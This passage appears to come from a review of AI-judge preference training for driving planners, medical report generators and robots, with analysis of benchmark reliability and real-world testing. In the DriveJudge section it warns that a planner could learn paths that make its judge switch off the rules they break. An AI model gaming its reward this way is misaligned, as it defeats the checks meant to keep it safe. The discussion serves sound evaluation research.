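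The dispute is about the judge's errors, which a policy learns when it is trained on the judge's choices. For example, because GREEN tolerates repeated findings, training on its choices more than doubled the length of chest X-ray reports. Supporters of automatic judges reply that human labels also contain mistakes. According to Yang and colleagues, preference training works only if the pairs show meaningful trade-offs and the choices reflect what people really prefer. An automatic judge helps with the first condition because it can compare many more outputs, but people are still needed to test the second.

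### Choosing among twelve driving plans

Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), in *VL-DPO*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge for a driving model, without training Gemini for the task. The driving model works from a map, the state of the traffic lights and the tracked movements of other road users. For each scene in Waymo's dataset of rare events, it proposes 12 paths for the next five seconds. Gemini then receives:

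- five views of the road ahead, taken one second apart, each combining three cameras
- a view from above for each path, with the lanes and other road users drawn in
- the car's speed and navigation command.

Following the prompt, Gemini describes the scene, lists the important objects, relates them to their surroundings, predicts their movements, identifies risks, recommends a manoeuvre and then picks the best path. It doesn't rank the other 11 paths. Each becomes the rejected path in a pair with the chosen one, and the driving model trains on the average DPO loss over the 11 pairs. If two paths differ by only a few centimetres and Gemini picks one, the other still counts as a rejected path in training.

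Gemini's picks scored only slightly better than the driving model's most probable path, with an average RFS of 7.30 compared with 7.23. The average distance from the raters' favourite path fell more clearly, from 3.19 m to 2.95 m. Xu and colleagues explain that RFS gives the full rating anywhere inside a trust region, so a closer match often doesn't change the score.

Training on these choices had a larger effect:

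| Training | RFS | Distance error |
|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| Gemini's pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation of the raters' favourite path | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation and human pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation and Gemini's pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

(The paper gives the first distance error as 3.19 m in its other tables.)

RFS rose 12% in total, but nearly two-thirds of that gain came from imitating the path that human raters had scored highest. Training on Gemini's pairs added 0.32 to the RFS of a planner that had already learned from human labels. Without those labels, training on the pairs raised RFS by 0.15 and made the distance error much worse.

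The experiment also lacks a version trained on randomly chosen paths. Samokhin and colleagues found that randomly built pairs could improve a report generator, so some of the gain here may come from the training method rather than Gemini's judgement.

Xu and colleagues also tried a simpler use of the judge. Gemini names a manoeuvre, such as "left lane change", and the driving model receives it as an input. This gave an RFS of 8.06 and a distance error of 2.72 m, but it requires running Gemini whenever the car drives, whereas the preference pairs require it only during training.

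### Creating wrong answers for medical images

*MMedPO* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2024) uses automatic models more narrowly. The preferred output is always the archived report or known correct answer, so no model is needed to choose the better of two outputs. Automatic models are used to create the rejected example and set how much it counts. The researchers trained LLaVA-Med 1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about medical images and writes reports.

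Half of the training pairs contain a false text. To produce it, LLaVA-Med writes several answers, and GPT-4o picks the one that most clearly contradicts the correct answer. If none is clearly wrong, GPT-4o writes a false version, for instance by changing the diagnosis. The error has to be plausible, because the model learns little from an error it can reject without using the image, such as a gallstone in the lung.

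The other half contain a damaged image. MedKLIP, a network that links medical images to disease terms, marks the area most likely to show disease, and a program adds random noise there. Training then makes the correct text less likely for the damaged image than for the original, so the model has to use that area.

Each pair also gets a weight. For a false text, three medical language models score its clinical relevance from 0 to 1. Each model accepts the previous score or replaces it, for up to five rounds, without seeing the image. For a damaged image, the weight comes from MedKLIP's confidence in the area it marked. Write $r_\theta(y, x)$ for the log-ratio of policy to reference probability, as in DPO, for text y given input x. With s′ as the weight and x* as the input for the rejected example, the loss is

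$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[s'\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_\theta(y_w, x) - r_\theta(y_l, x^*)\,]\big)\Big]$$

For a false text, x* is the same as x, while for a damaged image, the two texts are the same. The program keeps s′ between 0.75 and 1.25, so the heaviest pair counts at most 1.67 times as much as the lightest.

The next table compares MMedPO with ordinary DPO and with FiSAO, which uses feedback from the model's own image encoder. SLAKE is a set of questions about medical images, and the table gives accuracy on its closed-ended questions. For IU-Xray and MIMIC-CXR, which contain chest X-ray reports, Zhu and colleagues measured word overlap (BLEU).

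| Training | SLAKE accuracy | IU-Xray BLEU | MIMIC-CXR BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.3 | 14.6 | 10.3 |
| DPO | 62.0 | 16.1 | 11.2 |
| FiSAO | 70.5 | 21.1 | 11.3 |
| MMedPO | 73.1 | 23.5 | 12.9 |
| Imitation | 65.6 | 22.8 | 12.4 |
| Imitation and FiSAO | 70.8 | 23.6 | 13.0 |
| Imitation and MMedPO | 75.2 | 24.0 | 13.3 |

Zhu and colleagues report an average improvement of 51.7% over earlier methods at report writing, but MMedPO's lead over FiSAO in the table is only 12% to 14%. Training a model to imitate the archived reports produces most of the gain by itself. After this training, MMedPO scores 24.00 on IU-Xray and the older method POVID scores 23.95. MMedPO's advantage on SLAKE questions is larger and remains after imitation training.

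For damaged images, the relevance weights raised the average report score from 19.30 to 25.00 on IU-Xray but only from 7.17 to 7.24 on MIMIC-CXR. These results do not show whether a radiologist would prefer the reports. Zhu and colleagues checked clinical relevance with medical language models, the same kind of judge that had weighted the training pairs.

### Costs for robot attempts

A robot's attempt at a task can go well at one stage and badly at another. *GRAPE* (2024) therefore uses a vision-language model to divide a task into stages and propose cost functions for each, which help rank whole attempts. The costs for carrying a cup of coffee to a table might cover the grip, the distance from obstacles and the final position. If the model omitted a cost for tilting the cup, an attempt that spilled the coffee could rank above a slower one that didn't.

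GRAPE's training method barely raised the success rate in Xia and colleagues' comparison, but it was trained there on attempts supervised by an operator, so the result is little evidence about automatically proposed costs. ShieldVLA provides more direct evidence of the trade-off. When a plain collision signal replaced its checklist scores, the robot caused less harm but succeeded less often. The ShieldVLA comparison shows how the scores affected the policy, but not how often an operator would have agreed with them.

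### How often a judge agrees with a person

In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) measured agreement directly. They built 5,730 pairs of paths from NAVSIM scenes, and each pair contains the human driver's recorded path and a ready-made alternative. In 3,289 pairs, one path leaves its lane but makes more progress. In the other 2,441, the alternative makes more progress than the human's path, and both have perfect scores on everything else.

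The DriveCritic judge is a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. Its inputs are three camera images, a map of each path, the car's speed and acceleration, and the two paths' scores for lane keeping and progress. Training began with 1,100 examples of reasoning written by GPT-5, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices. The test used 1,166 separate pairs.

| Judge | Agreement with the annotator |
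|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% |
| Same 7B model, untrained | 48.0% |
| OpenAI o3, untrained | 53.3% |
| GPT-5, untrained | 55.2% |
| Image classifier trained on the pairs | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% |

EPDMS did worse than chance partly because Song and colleagues chose scenes they expected it to misjudge. The first stage of training was necessary, because reinforcement learning without it lowered the model's agreement to 46.4%.

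One of the paper's authors labelled the whole test set behind these figures, and the team did not measure how often a second person would agree with those labels. For the training pairs, the team assumed that the human driver's path was better in every lane-keeping pair and had GPT-5 label the rest.

The annotator preferred the human driver's path in 912 of the 1,166 test pairs, so a rule that always chose that path would agree with the annotator 78.2% of the time, slightly more often than DriveCritic's 76%. DriveCritic can't use this rule because its input doesn't identify the human driver's path, but the comparison shows that its level of agreement is modest.

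GPT-5 did much better when given instructions drawn from the annotator's guideline, agreeing with the annotator on 82% of the pairs that differed only in progress. The annotator had refined the guideline while labelling the test set, so this figure may be too high. Still, it suggests that experts can save time by writing down their criteria, as the dermatologist did for *Doctor Approved*.

DriveCritic also changed its verdict in 18.2% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two paths. In each of those pairs, exactly one of its two answers matched the annotator's, so its agreement on the remaining pairs was about 82%. A developer could run the judge on both orders and discard the pairs where its verdict changes, but this would remove some of the difficult cases that a planner most needs to learn from.

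RadCliQ, an automatic score for radiology reports, is based on radiologists' error counts. However, it compares a draft with the archived report and does not use the scan, so its agreement with experts is not evidence that a vision-language model can judge a report from the image.

### Letting the judge choose the rules

A vision-language model may identify why a car has moved over but be unable to tell whether it is 40 or 60 cm from the centre of its lane. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a model to decide from the scene which of seven EPDMS rules are relevant, and ordinary software to calculate the score for each rule.

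Write $s_m$ for the score on rule m, $w_m$ for its weight, and $g_m$ for the model's decision, which is 1 if the rule applies and 0 if it doesn't. The total is

$$S = \prod_{m \in \text{hard}} \big(g_m s_m + 1 - g_m\big) \times \frac{\sum_{m \in \text{soft}} g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_{m \in \text{soft}} g_m w_m}$$

The hard rules cover collisions, leaving the road and driving against traffic. The soft rules cover time to collision, lane keeping, progress and comfort. If a car uses the opposite lane to pass a construction site, its direction score may be 0, which would make the whole score 0. When the model classifies the direction rule as not applicable, the direction score becomes 1 and the other rules determine the whole score.

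To train the model, human annotators watched driving that had scored badly on the rules and decided whether it was reasonable in the circumstances. This produced 33,577 labelled two-second clips. If the annotators called a clip reasonable although it broke a rule, its label trained the model to ignore that rule.

Sun and colleagues kept 1,083 of these clips for testing. Their main measure, AUC, is the probability that a judge scores a reasonable clip higher than an unreasonable one, so guessing gives 50%.

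| Judge | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, untrained | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3.1, untrained | 56.6% |
| EPDMS | 57.7% |
| 2B model trained to give a score directly | 68.7% |
| 2B model trained to choose rules | 78.0% |
| 8B model trained to choose rules | 78.9% |

GPT-5.4's plain accuracy is much higher, at 76.7%, but a judge that approved every clip would get the same score because 76.7% of the test clips were reasonable. Newer models may have better spatial judgement, but developers would need to test them the same way before relying on their labels. The nine-point gap between the two 2B models supports leaving measurements to software.

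Sun and colleagues suggest using DriveJudge as a training reward in future work. This would be risky because the judge can switch off any rule, including the one for collisions. The planned path is drawn on the judge's input images, so a planner could learn to produce paths that make the judge switch off the rules they break. Keeping the collision rule always on would prevent the most dangerous form of this.

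### Blind spots and noisy labels

A judge's errors do the most damage when the policy makes the same ones. If a planner and its judge both fail to detect low kerbs, the judge won't penalize the planner for hitting them. The risk is greater when both share a base model. DriveCritic also works from a single moment, so it can misjudge scenes where a traffic light is changing.

Training can also go wrong when the judge has information the policy lacks. In VL-DPO, Gemini receives camera images, while the driving model receives a map and tracked objects. Gemini might choose a slower path because of a flock of birds, but if the tracking software misses the birds, the driving model can learn only to slow down on similar roads.

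Whether an automatic judge's errors are random matters more than how many it makes. If 76 of 100 labels are right, the 24 wrong ones cancel out 24 right ones, leaving a net 52. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so matching the information in one perfect label takes about 1/0.52², or 3.7, such labels. At 55.2% accuracy, it takes about 92. A cheap judge could supply that many, but if the judge always misses low kerbs, more labels reinforce the mistake. One response is Yang and colleagues' CPO++, which alters the perceived scene and the reasoning during preference training to make misleading associations less likely to determine the preference.

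Human labels are noisy as well. Sun and colleagues dropped 304 of DriveCritic's 1,166 test pairs because they found no clear winner, often when both paths were safe and differed only slightly in progress. On the remaining 862, DriveJudge agreed with the labels 82.8% of the time and DriveCritic 76.3%. Agreement with DriveCritic's labels is an uncertain measure of a judge's quality, since another team considered about a quarter of them arbitrary.

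However, the dropped pairs don't look like a random selection of close calls. Choosing the path nearest to the recording always selects the human driver's path. This matched the annotator's preference in 912 of the original pairs and, based on the accuracy that Sun and colleagues report, in 608 of the remaining ones. The difference is 304, so if the labels stayed the same, the annotator had preferred the human driver's path in every dropped pair. The annotator also preferred the human's slower path in exactly 304 of the progress-only pairs.

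When two paths differ only in speed, EPDMS always scores the faster one higher, and its number of correct answers barely changed, from about 483 to 487. The filtered test therefore probably contains no pair in which the paths differ only in speed and the slower one is better. A driving judge needs to recognise when slower driving is better, and the higher agreement figures do not show that DriveJudge can.

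Developers can check a judge against a small sample of expert labels. If the judge agrees with the experts on 76% of 200 pairs, the true agreement rate is probably between 70% and 82%. But if low kerbs appear in 1% of scenes, only about two of the 200 pairs will include one, so the sample should include extra cases of known hazards. Developers also need to repeat the check after training, because the policy will have moved towards whatever the judge rewards.

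### A test with equal budgets

The most direct test would train three copies of one imitation-trained policy on choices between the same outputs. Experts would make the choices for the first copy and an automatic judge for the second, while the third would train on random choices. Experts who had not labelled the training data or written the judge's instructions would then compare the results without knowing which copy had produced them. They would need to judge about 800 pairs to reliably detect a 55–45 preference between two copies.

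"Equal budgets" can mean an equal number of labels or an equal cost. Comparing equal numbers of labels shows whose individual judgements are better, while comparing at equal cost shows whether a developer should spend a fixed sum on a few expert labels or many automatic ones.

VL-DPO comes close to this test because it trained the same driving model on human pairs and on Gemini's pairs. Training on Gemini's pairs gave an RFS 0.15 higher, but training on human pairs gave a distance error 0.21 m lower. Each scene supplied up to three human pairs and 11 from Gemini, but these counts exaggerate the difference in information. Gemini's 11 pairs all came from picking one of 12 paths, which provides about 3.6 bits, while ranking three paths provides about 2.6 bits.

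The human pairs also came from paths that Waymo had selected for rating, while Gemini compared the driving model's own proposals. Both versions had already learned from the raters' favourite path. Xu and colleagues scored them with Waymo's existing ratings, so no new experts judged the trained models. The result supports using an automatic judge after the planner has learned the basics from human labels, but it doesn't show that the judge could replace those labels.

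## Whether the gains hold on roads, in clinics and on physical robots

Even a judge that agreed with experts about every pair of paths would be assessing planned paths rather than actual driving. Researchers justify preference and reward training by its effects in use, such as fewer crashes or fewer missed diagnoses, but most of the gains described so far come from recorded data or simulators.

One reason to rely on these results is that testing a car's braking on real pedestrians would be unethical. However, training can fit a policy to the test. In simulated drives run by Zhu and colleagues, for instance, reward training helped three planners when a controller smoothed their plans but harmed them without that smoothing.

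### From recorded scenes to simulated drives

The easiest check is to compare a planner's score on recorded scenes with its score in a closed-loop simulator, where its actions affect what happens next. *NAVSIM* made this comparison in 2024 and found that PDMS tracked closed-loop scores more closely than an older measure based on position and heading errors did.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared NAVSIM with Bench2Drive. The researchers, who work at the car-parts maker Bosch, ran no new tests. They collected published results and found eight planners with complete scores on both benchmarks:

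| Planner | PDMS | Collision score | Progress | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

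The rank correlation between PDMS and the driving score is 0.90, where 1 means the planners rank in the same order on both and 0 means no relation. Distance error was a much worse predictor of the driving score, with a correlation of −0.36 among seven planners, which could easily be due to chance. A perfect predictor would reach −1, because a lower error is better.

PDMS is least reliable among the best planners, where developers most need it. All the disagreements in the table are among the top five, and for those five alone the correlation is 0.6. Yang and colleagues list both scores for AutoVLA, EvaDrive and DriveDPO, three more planners trained on rewards or preferences. Adding them to the eight lowers the correlation to about 0.63, mainly because EvaDrive has the highest PDMS of all but a driving score of only 65. Some of that drop may occur because developers sometimes test different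 versions of a planner on the two benchmarks. Wang and colleagues tried to exclude such cases.

Of the terms in PDMS, progress had the highest correlation with the driving score (0.83) and collisions had the lowest (0.45). A simple sum of the progress and road-departure scores, with no collision term, predicted the planners' order as well as PDMS did. The eight collision scores lie within 1.7 points of one another, too close to separate the planners, so the low correlation doesn't show that collisions matter less. With only eight planners, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.97 for progress and from about −0.4 to 0.9 for collisions.

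SafeDrive has the best collision score but comes fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, because Bench2Drive can multiply a score by 0.7 when a car drives too slowly. However, the results they compare use a version of the test that reports slow driving separately and doesn't deduct points for it. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both beat it on Bench2Drive. The reason for its low score is therefore unclear, though chance may explain part of it, since the same planner's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

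The study also compares planners that differ in their networks, sensors and training data, but a developer needs to know whether a higher score after reward training means that the same planner now drives better.

### The same planner before and after training

In *World Engine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this by training one planner in several ways. They ran an imitation-trained planner through recorded drives to find scenes where it crashed or left the road, then rebuilt those scenes as three-dimensional models that can produce camera images from new positions. A diffusion model varied the surrounding traffic's behaviour, for example by making a car cut in. They trained the planner in these scenes with rewards for safety, comfort and progress, and used a KL penalty to keep it close to its original behaviour. Zhu and colleagues later ran their tests in the same simulator.

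The table shows results on rare, dangerous scenes from the nuPlan dataset that the planner had not trained on. In the closed-loop test, the planner succeeded if it drove for four seconds without colliding or leaving the road.

| Further training | Open-loop PDMS | Closed-loop success | Closed-loop progress | Closed-loop PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1 | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Recordings of common scenes | 49.4 | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 |
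| Recordings of rare scenes | 59.2 | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 62.7 | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Simulated drives in rare scenes | 61.9 | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Simulated drives with generated traffic | 59.8 | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

Training on recordings of rare scenes raised the open-loop score by 12 points but did not change the success rate. The full method, in the last row, reached almost the same open-loop score, and its success rate was 15.5 percentage points higher. A developer who looked only at open-loop scores would have picked the synthetic replays instead.

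However, a car can succeed in this test without getting anywhere. The planner trained on synthetic replays had the second-highest success rate and by far the lowest progress. Compared with simulated drives alone, generated traffic raised the success rate by 11 points but lowered progress by 9, so some of the added safety came from driving shorter distances. The full method still made slightly more progress than the original planner.

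*World Engine* provides good evidence that practice in simulated drives carries over to new scenes in the same simulator, but it doesn't settle whether the gains carry over to real roads. The simulated images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path, and the generated pedestrians and cyclists are less realistic than the cars, so a planner could learn to rely on either flaw.

Other experiments found that better open-loop scores did not guarantee better driving. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), open-loop training made one model's closed-loop driving worse. Closed-loop training then reduced its pedestrian collision rate to 0.123, below the original model's.

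*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) found a systematic speed error that a reward for good trajectories did not correct. The error was 0.18 m/s in the released planner, 0.64 m/s after further imitation training and 0.70 m/s after training on the reward, although the open-loop score rose. A different reinforcement learning method raised the closed-loop success rate from 82.2% to 95.2%.

The same paper shows how much a planner's score can depend on the car's camera. When its team converted images from their front camera to resemble those from the camera used in the planner's original training, the score rose from 0.623 to 0.691 without any change to the planner's weights. A manufacturer that moved a planner to a car with a different camera could lose as much performance as reward training had added.

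A real improvement can also be limited to one skill. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapted the production model of openpilot, a driver-assistance system, by training 5% of its parameters in reconstructed scenes. The car followed its route better, but it caused front collisions in 15 scenes both before and after training. The training corrected only the steering path, and braking still depended on the original model and a fixed rule.

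Learned policies still often fail in dangerous situations. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a test on 28 kinds of event in which the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases, while a rule-based planner succeeded in 81%.

### Production software and real cars

The World Engine team also applied its method to Huawei's Advanced Driving System, which runs in more than a million vehicles. The starting model was trained on over 80,000 hours of driving in more than 100 cities. For the tests, Huawei's quality-assurance system fed simulated sensor data to the computer used in the vehicles, so the results include any delays on that hardware.

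| Simulated test | Scenarios | Event | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | 15.8% |
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | Collisions at intersections | 24.1% |
| Vehicles cutting in | 643 | Collisions | 45.5% |
| Common driving | 10,986 | Collisions with moving objects | 13.2% |
| Common driving | 10,986 | Collisions with static objects | 20.0% |

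The consistent direction of these results is more persuasive than any single figure. Drops from 11 collisions to 6 and from 110 to 60 are both 45.5% reductions, but the first could easily be due to chance.

The team then drove both versions for about 200 km in Shanghai. They covered a 65 km route of mostly urban motorways and elevated roads twice by day, and a 70 km route of town and residential roads once at night. The safety driver never had to intervene with the trained version and intervened once with the original, when a car began to merge from the next lane and the model tried to accelerate. The other driver had to abandon the lane change.

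This is one of the few direct comparisons on a public road, but it provides almost no evidence about which version is safer. If the two versions were equally safe and one intervention occurred in their combined 400 km, there would be a 50% chance of it happening with the original version. The trained version handled a similar merge well, but traffic conditions are never exactly the same twice. Several of the researchers also work for Huawei, which makes the system.

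*RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner, developed partly by Horizon Robotics, that made larger gains in simulation. One network proposes paths, and a second is trained by reinforcement learning to choose those that turn out well over a whole drive. On 512 risky clips, the planner's collision rate was 23.4%, compared with 53.3% for a comparable planner trained by imitation. Its at-fault collision rate was 9.2%, compared with 26.4% for the other planner.

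These rates are high because the team selected dangerous clips. The team chose them partly by how badly the imitation-trained path generator did, which would also make any planner built on that generator look worse in the comparison. But older planners crashed in more than half of the clips too, so the selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

RAD-2 collided in 25.0% of 256 other clips with realistic camera images. Senna-2, the next best planner, collided in 26.9%, or about five more clips. The two had almost equal rates of collisions that were the car's fault.

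Gao and colleagues report improved "perceived safety" and smoother driving for real vehicles in complex city traffic. Perceived safety matters to passengers, but it doesn't measure how many collisions a car avoids. A car that brakes gently can feel safe even when it leaves too little room to stop.

Yang and colleagues also mention HDP, which reports tests on real roads, and DriveAnchor, which reports validation on a real vehicle. They conclude that such results can't be compared across papers because the vehicles, sensors, situations and measures all differ. If one car needs an intervention every 50 km in a crowded city centre and another every 500 km on a motorway, the first may well have the better planner. A fair comparison would put both planners in the same car and alternate them on the same route, with safety drivers who didn't know which was active.

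A planner trained on human preferences has also driven a test vehicle. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) describes a small set of added weights trained with DPO on pairs labelled by people. In April 2026, its developers validated these weights on an electric vehicle less than 3 m long, with software limiting its speed to 40 km/h. They also ran the vehicle with added weights trained on a reward, but tested the paper's new DPO variants only in simulation. The validation shows that such a planner can operate a vehicle, but showing that the preferences made it safer would require drives with and without the added weights.

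Company announcements can also show that a system is in use without showing its effect. China Daily (2025) reported that Huawei's ADS 4.0, which includes a cloud-based "world engine", began appearing in vehicles in September 2025. The newspaper also cited a white paper claiming that world models, which generate or predict driving scenes, can cut costs by nearly 50%. Neither statement includes crash rates for the cars. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports fewer collisions after closed-loop training, but in simulations built from NAVSIM scenes.

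### How much a trial without harm can show

Serious accidents are rare, so a trial can easily end without one. Suppose each trial has a probability p of causing harm, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials with no harm is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The highest rate still consistent with a harmless result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, gives

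$$p \approx \frac{-\log 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the sizes of some tests in this field. Only the Shanghai drive recorded no events of the kind shown, so the other rows give the best result a test of that size could have produced.

| Size of test | Highest rate consistent with no events |
|---|---|
| 33 radiology reports | 1 major error in 11 reports |
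| 80 attempts by a robot arm | 1 accident in 27 attempts |
| 200 simulated robot episodes | 1 violation in 67 episodes |
| 200 km of driving | 1 intervention in 67 km |

In the United States, traffic kills roughly one person for every 100 million miles driven. To show with this rule that an automated car's death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive it about 300 million miles without a death.

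Developers therefore count more frequent events, such as interventions. Comparing two versions still requires long tests. Suppose the original planner needs one intervention every 200 km and training halves that rate. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, each version would have to drive about 9,000 km, 45 times the distance driven in Shanghai.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble later use. Two hundred kilometres in dry weather provide little information about driving in snow, and repeating one route is less informative than driving several. Simulators can run any number of trials, but a million simulated drives without a crash put an upper bound on the crash rate only in the simulator. If simulated cyclists never swerve, more drives won't show how the planner responds when a cyclist swerves.

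### Reports in clinical use

A report generator's score can also differ from its usefulness in practice. Banerjee and colleagues trained a model to stop inventing comparisons with earlier scans, and the setting that did best on the automatic count did worst in the expert review.

That review is closer to a clinical test than an automatic score is, but it covered only 33 reports from each version. Before training, 21 of the 33 had major errors, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to 78%. Sun and colleagues' pathologist judged far more images, but those were synthetic cells meant for training a classifier, so they would affect patients only through that classifier.

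To test report generators in clinical use, a study would have radiologists read scans with drafts from the original model, drafts from the trained model, and no draft. It would then compare the signed reports with more reliable evidence, such as a later CT scan or a biopsy. Measuring errors in the drafts is not enough, because radiologists edit them before signing. A radiologist may correct every mistake, which protects the patient but may take extra time, or may trust a fluent draft and miss a nodule they would have seen without it. Preference training could make this second problem worse if it improved the writing more than the accuracy of the findings.

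Such a study would need many more cases. Suppose radiologists miss a serious finding in 2% of scans with the original drafts and in 1% with the improved ones. Detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 2,300 scans for each model. At three minutes per scan, that is around 115 hours of reading for each, not counting the time needed to establish the correct answers. Researchers could use fewer scans by including a higher proportion of patients with serious findings, but the results would then show less about false alarms in ordinary practice.

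### Physical robots

Robotics researchers have tested more of their trained policies on physical robots. For example, Xia and colleagues' robot arm succeeded in 45 of 80 attempts after learning from an operator's corrections, compared with 25 before. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and it shows that this training can improve a real robot's performance on a task. Most of the driving studies do not show a similar improvement in real cars.

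These trials provide the strongest evidence from physical robots, but they measured whether the robot finished the job. The strongest evidence about safety comes from SafeVLA and ShieldVLA, which trained robots to avoid harm and reported results from simulated homes, rooms and robot arms. A more competent robot may also be somewhat safer, because one that grips a cup properly drops fewer cups, but success rates don't measure how much safer.

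Physical tests can also reveal problems that don't appear in simulation. In their survey of robot safety, Li and colleagues point out that a correct decision can come too late to help if a safety check delays it. This delay has no effect in a simulator that pauses while the model computes, but a real arm keeps moving, and at half a metre per second it travels 10 cm in a fifth of a second.

Researchers could measure harm without endangering anyone by placing a dummy hand with force sensors in the robot's workspace and recording every contact. To show that the arm touches the hand in fewer than one attempt in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 attempts without contact, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each. They could compare two policies faster by placing the dummy where contact is likely, but the results would no longer estimate the contact rate in ordinary use.

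### What approval requires

Regulators and standards bodies assess a finished product in defined conditions, whereas the studies compare average scores for one part of it. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety work with tests on a track and on public roads. A high PDMS could support such an audit but couldn't replace it, because the score doesn't measure the car's brakes, its sensors or how it returns control to the driver.

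The US Food and Drug Administration clears much imaging software by comparing it with a device already on the market. The maker has to show how the product performs for a stated medical purpose. A higher CheXbert F1 on archived reports doesn't establish that, because radiologists left findings out of some of those reports.

For industrial robots, ISO 10218, revised in 2025, requires an assessment of the risks where the robot will work and reliable protective functions such as an emergency stop. A factory can meet many of these requirements with fences, speed limits and separate safety controls, regardless of the reward the robot was trained on. These safeguards protect people even when the robot's policy makes a mistake. The standard doesn't cover home robots, such as one that folds laundry, and the same approach is harder to apply there because a fence would get in the way of the robot's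 work.

Preference and reward training adds another difficulty because developers can repeat it whenever they collect new failures. Each round produces a different policy, so the distance driven by the previous policy is only partial evidence about the new one. *World Engine* found that several rounds tended to make its small research planner unstable. A developer who retrains every month would therefore need tests that can find new faults within a month, which may be too little time for 9,000 km of supervised driving with each version.
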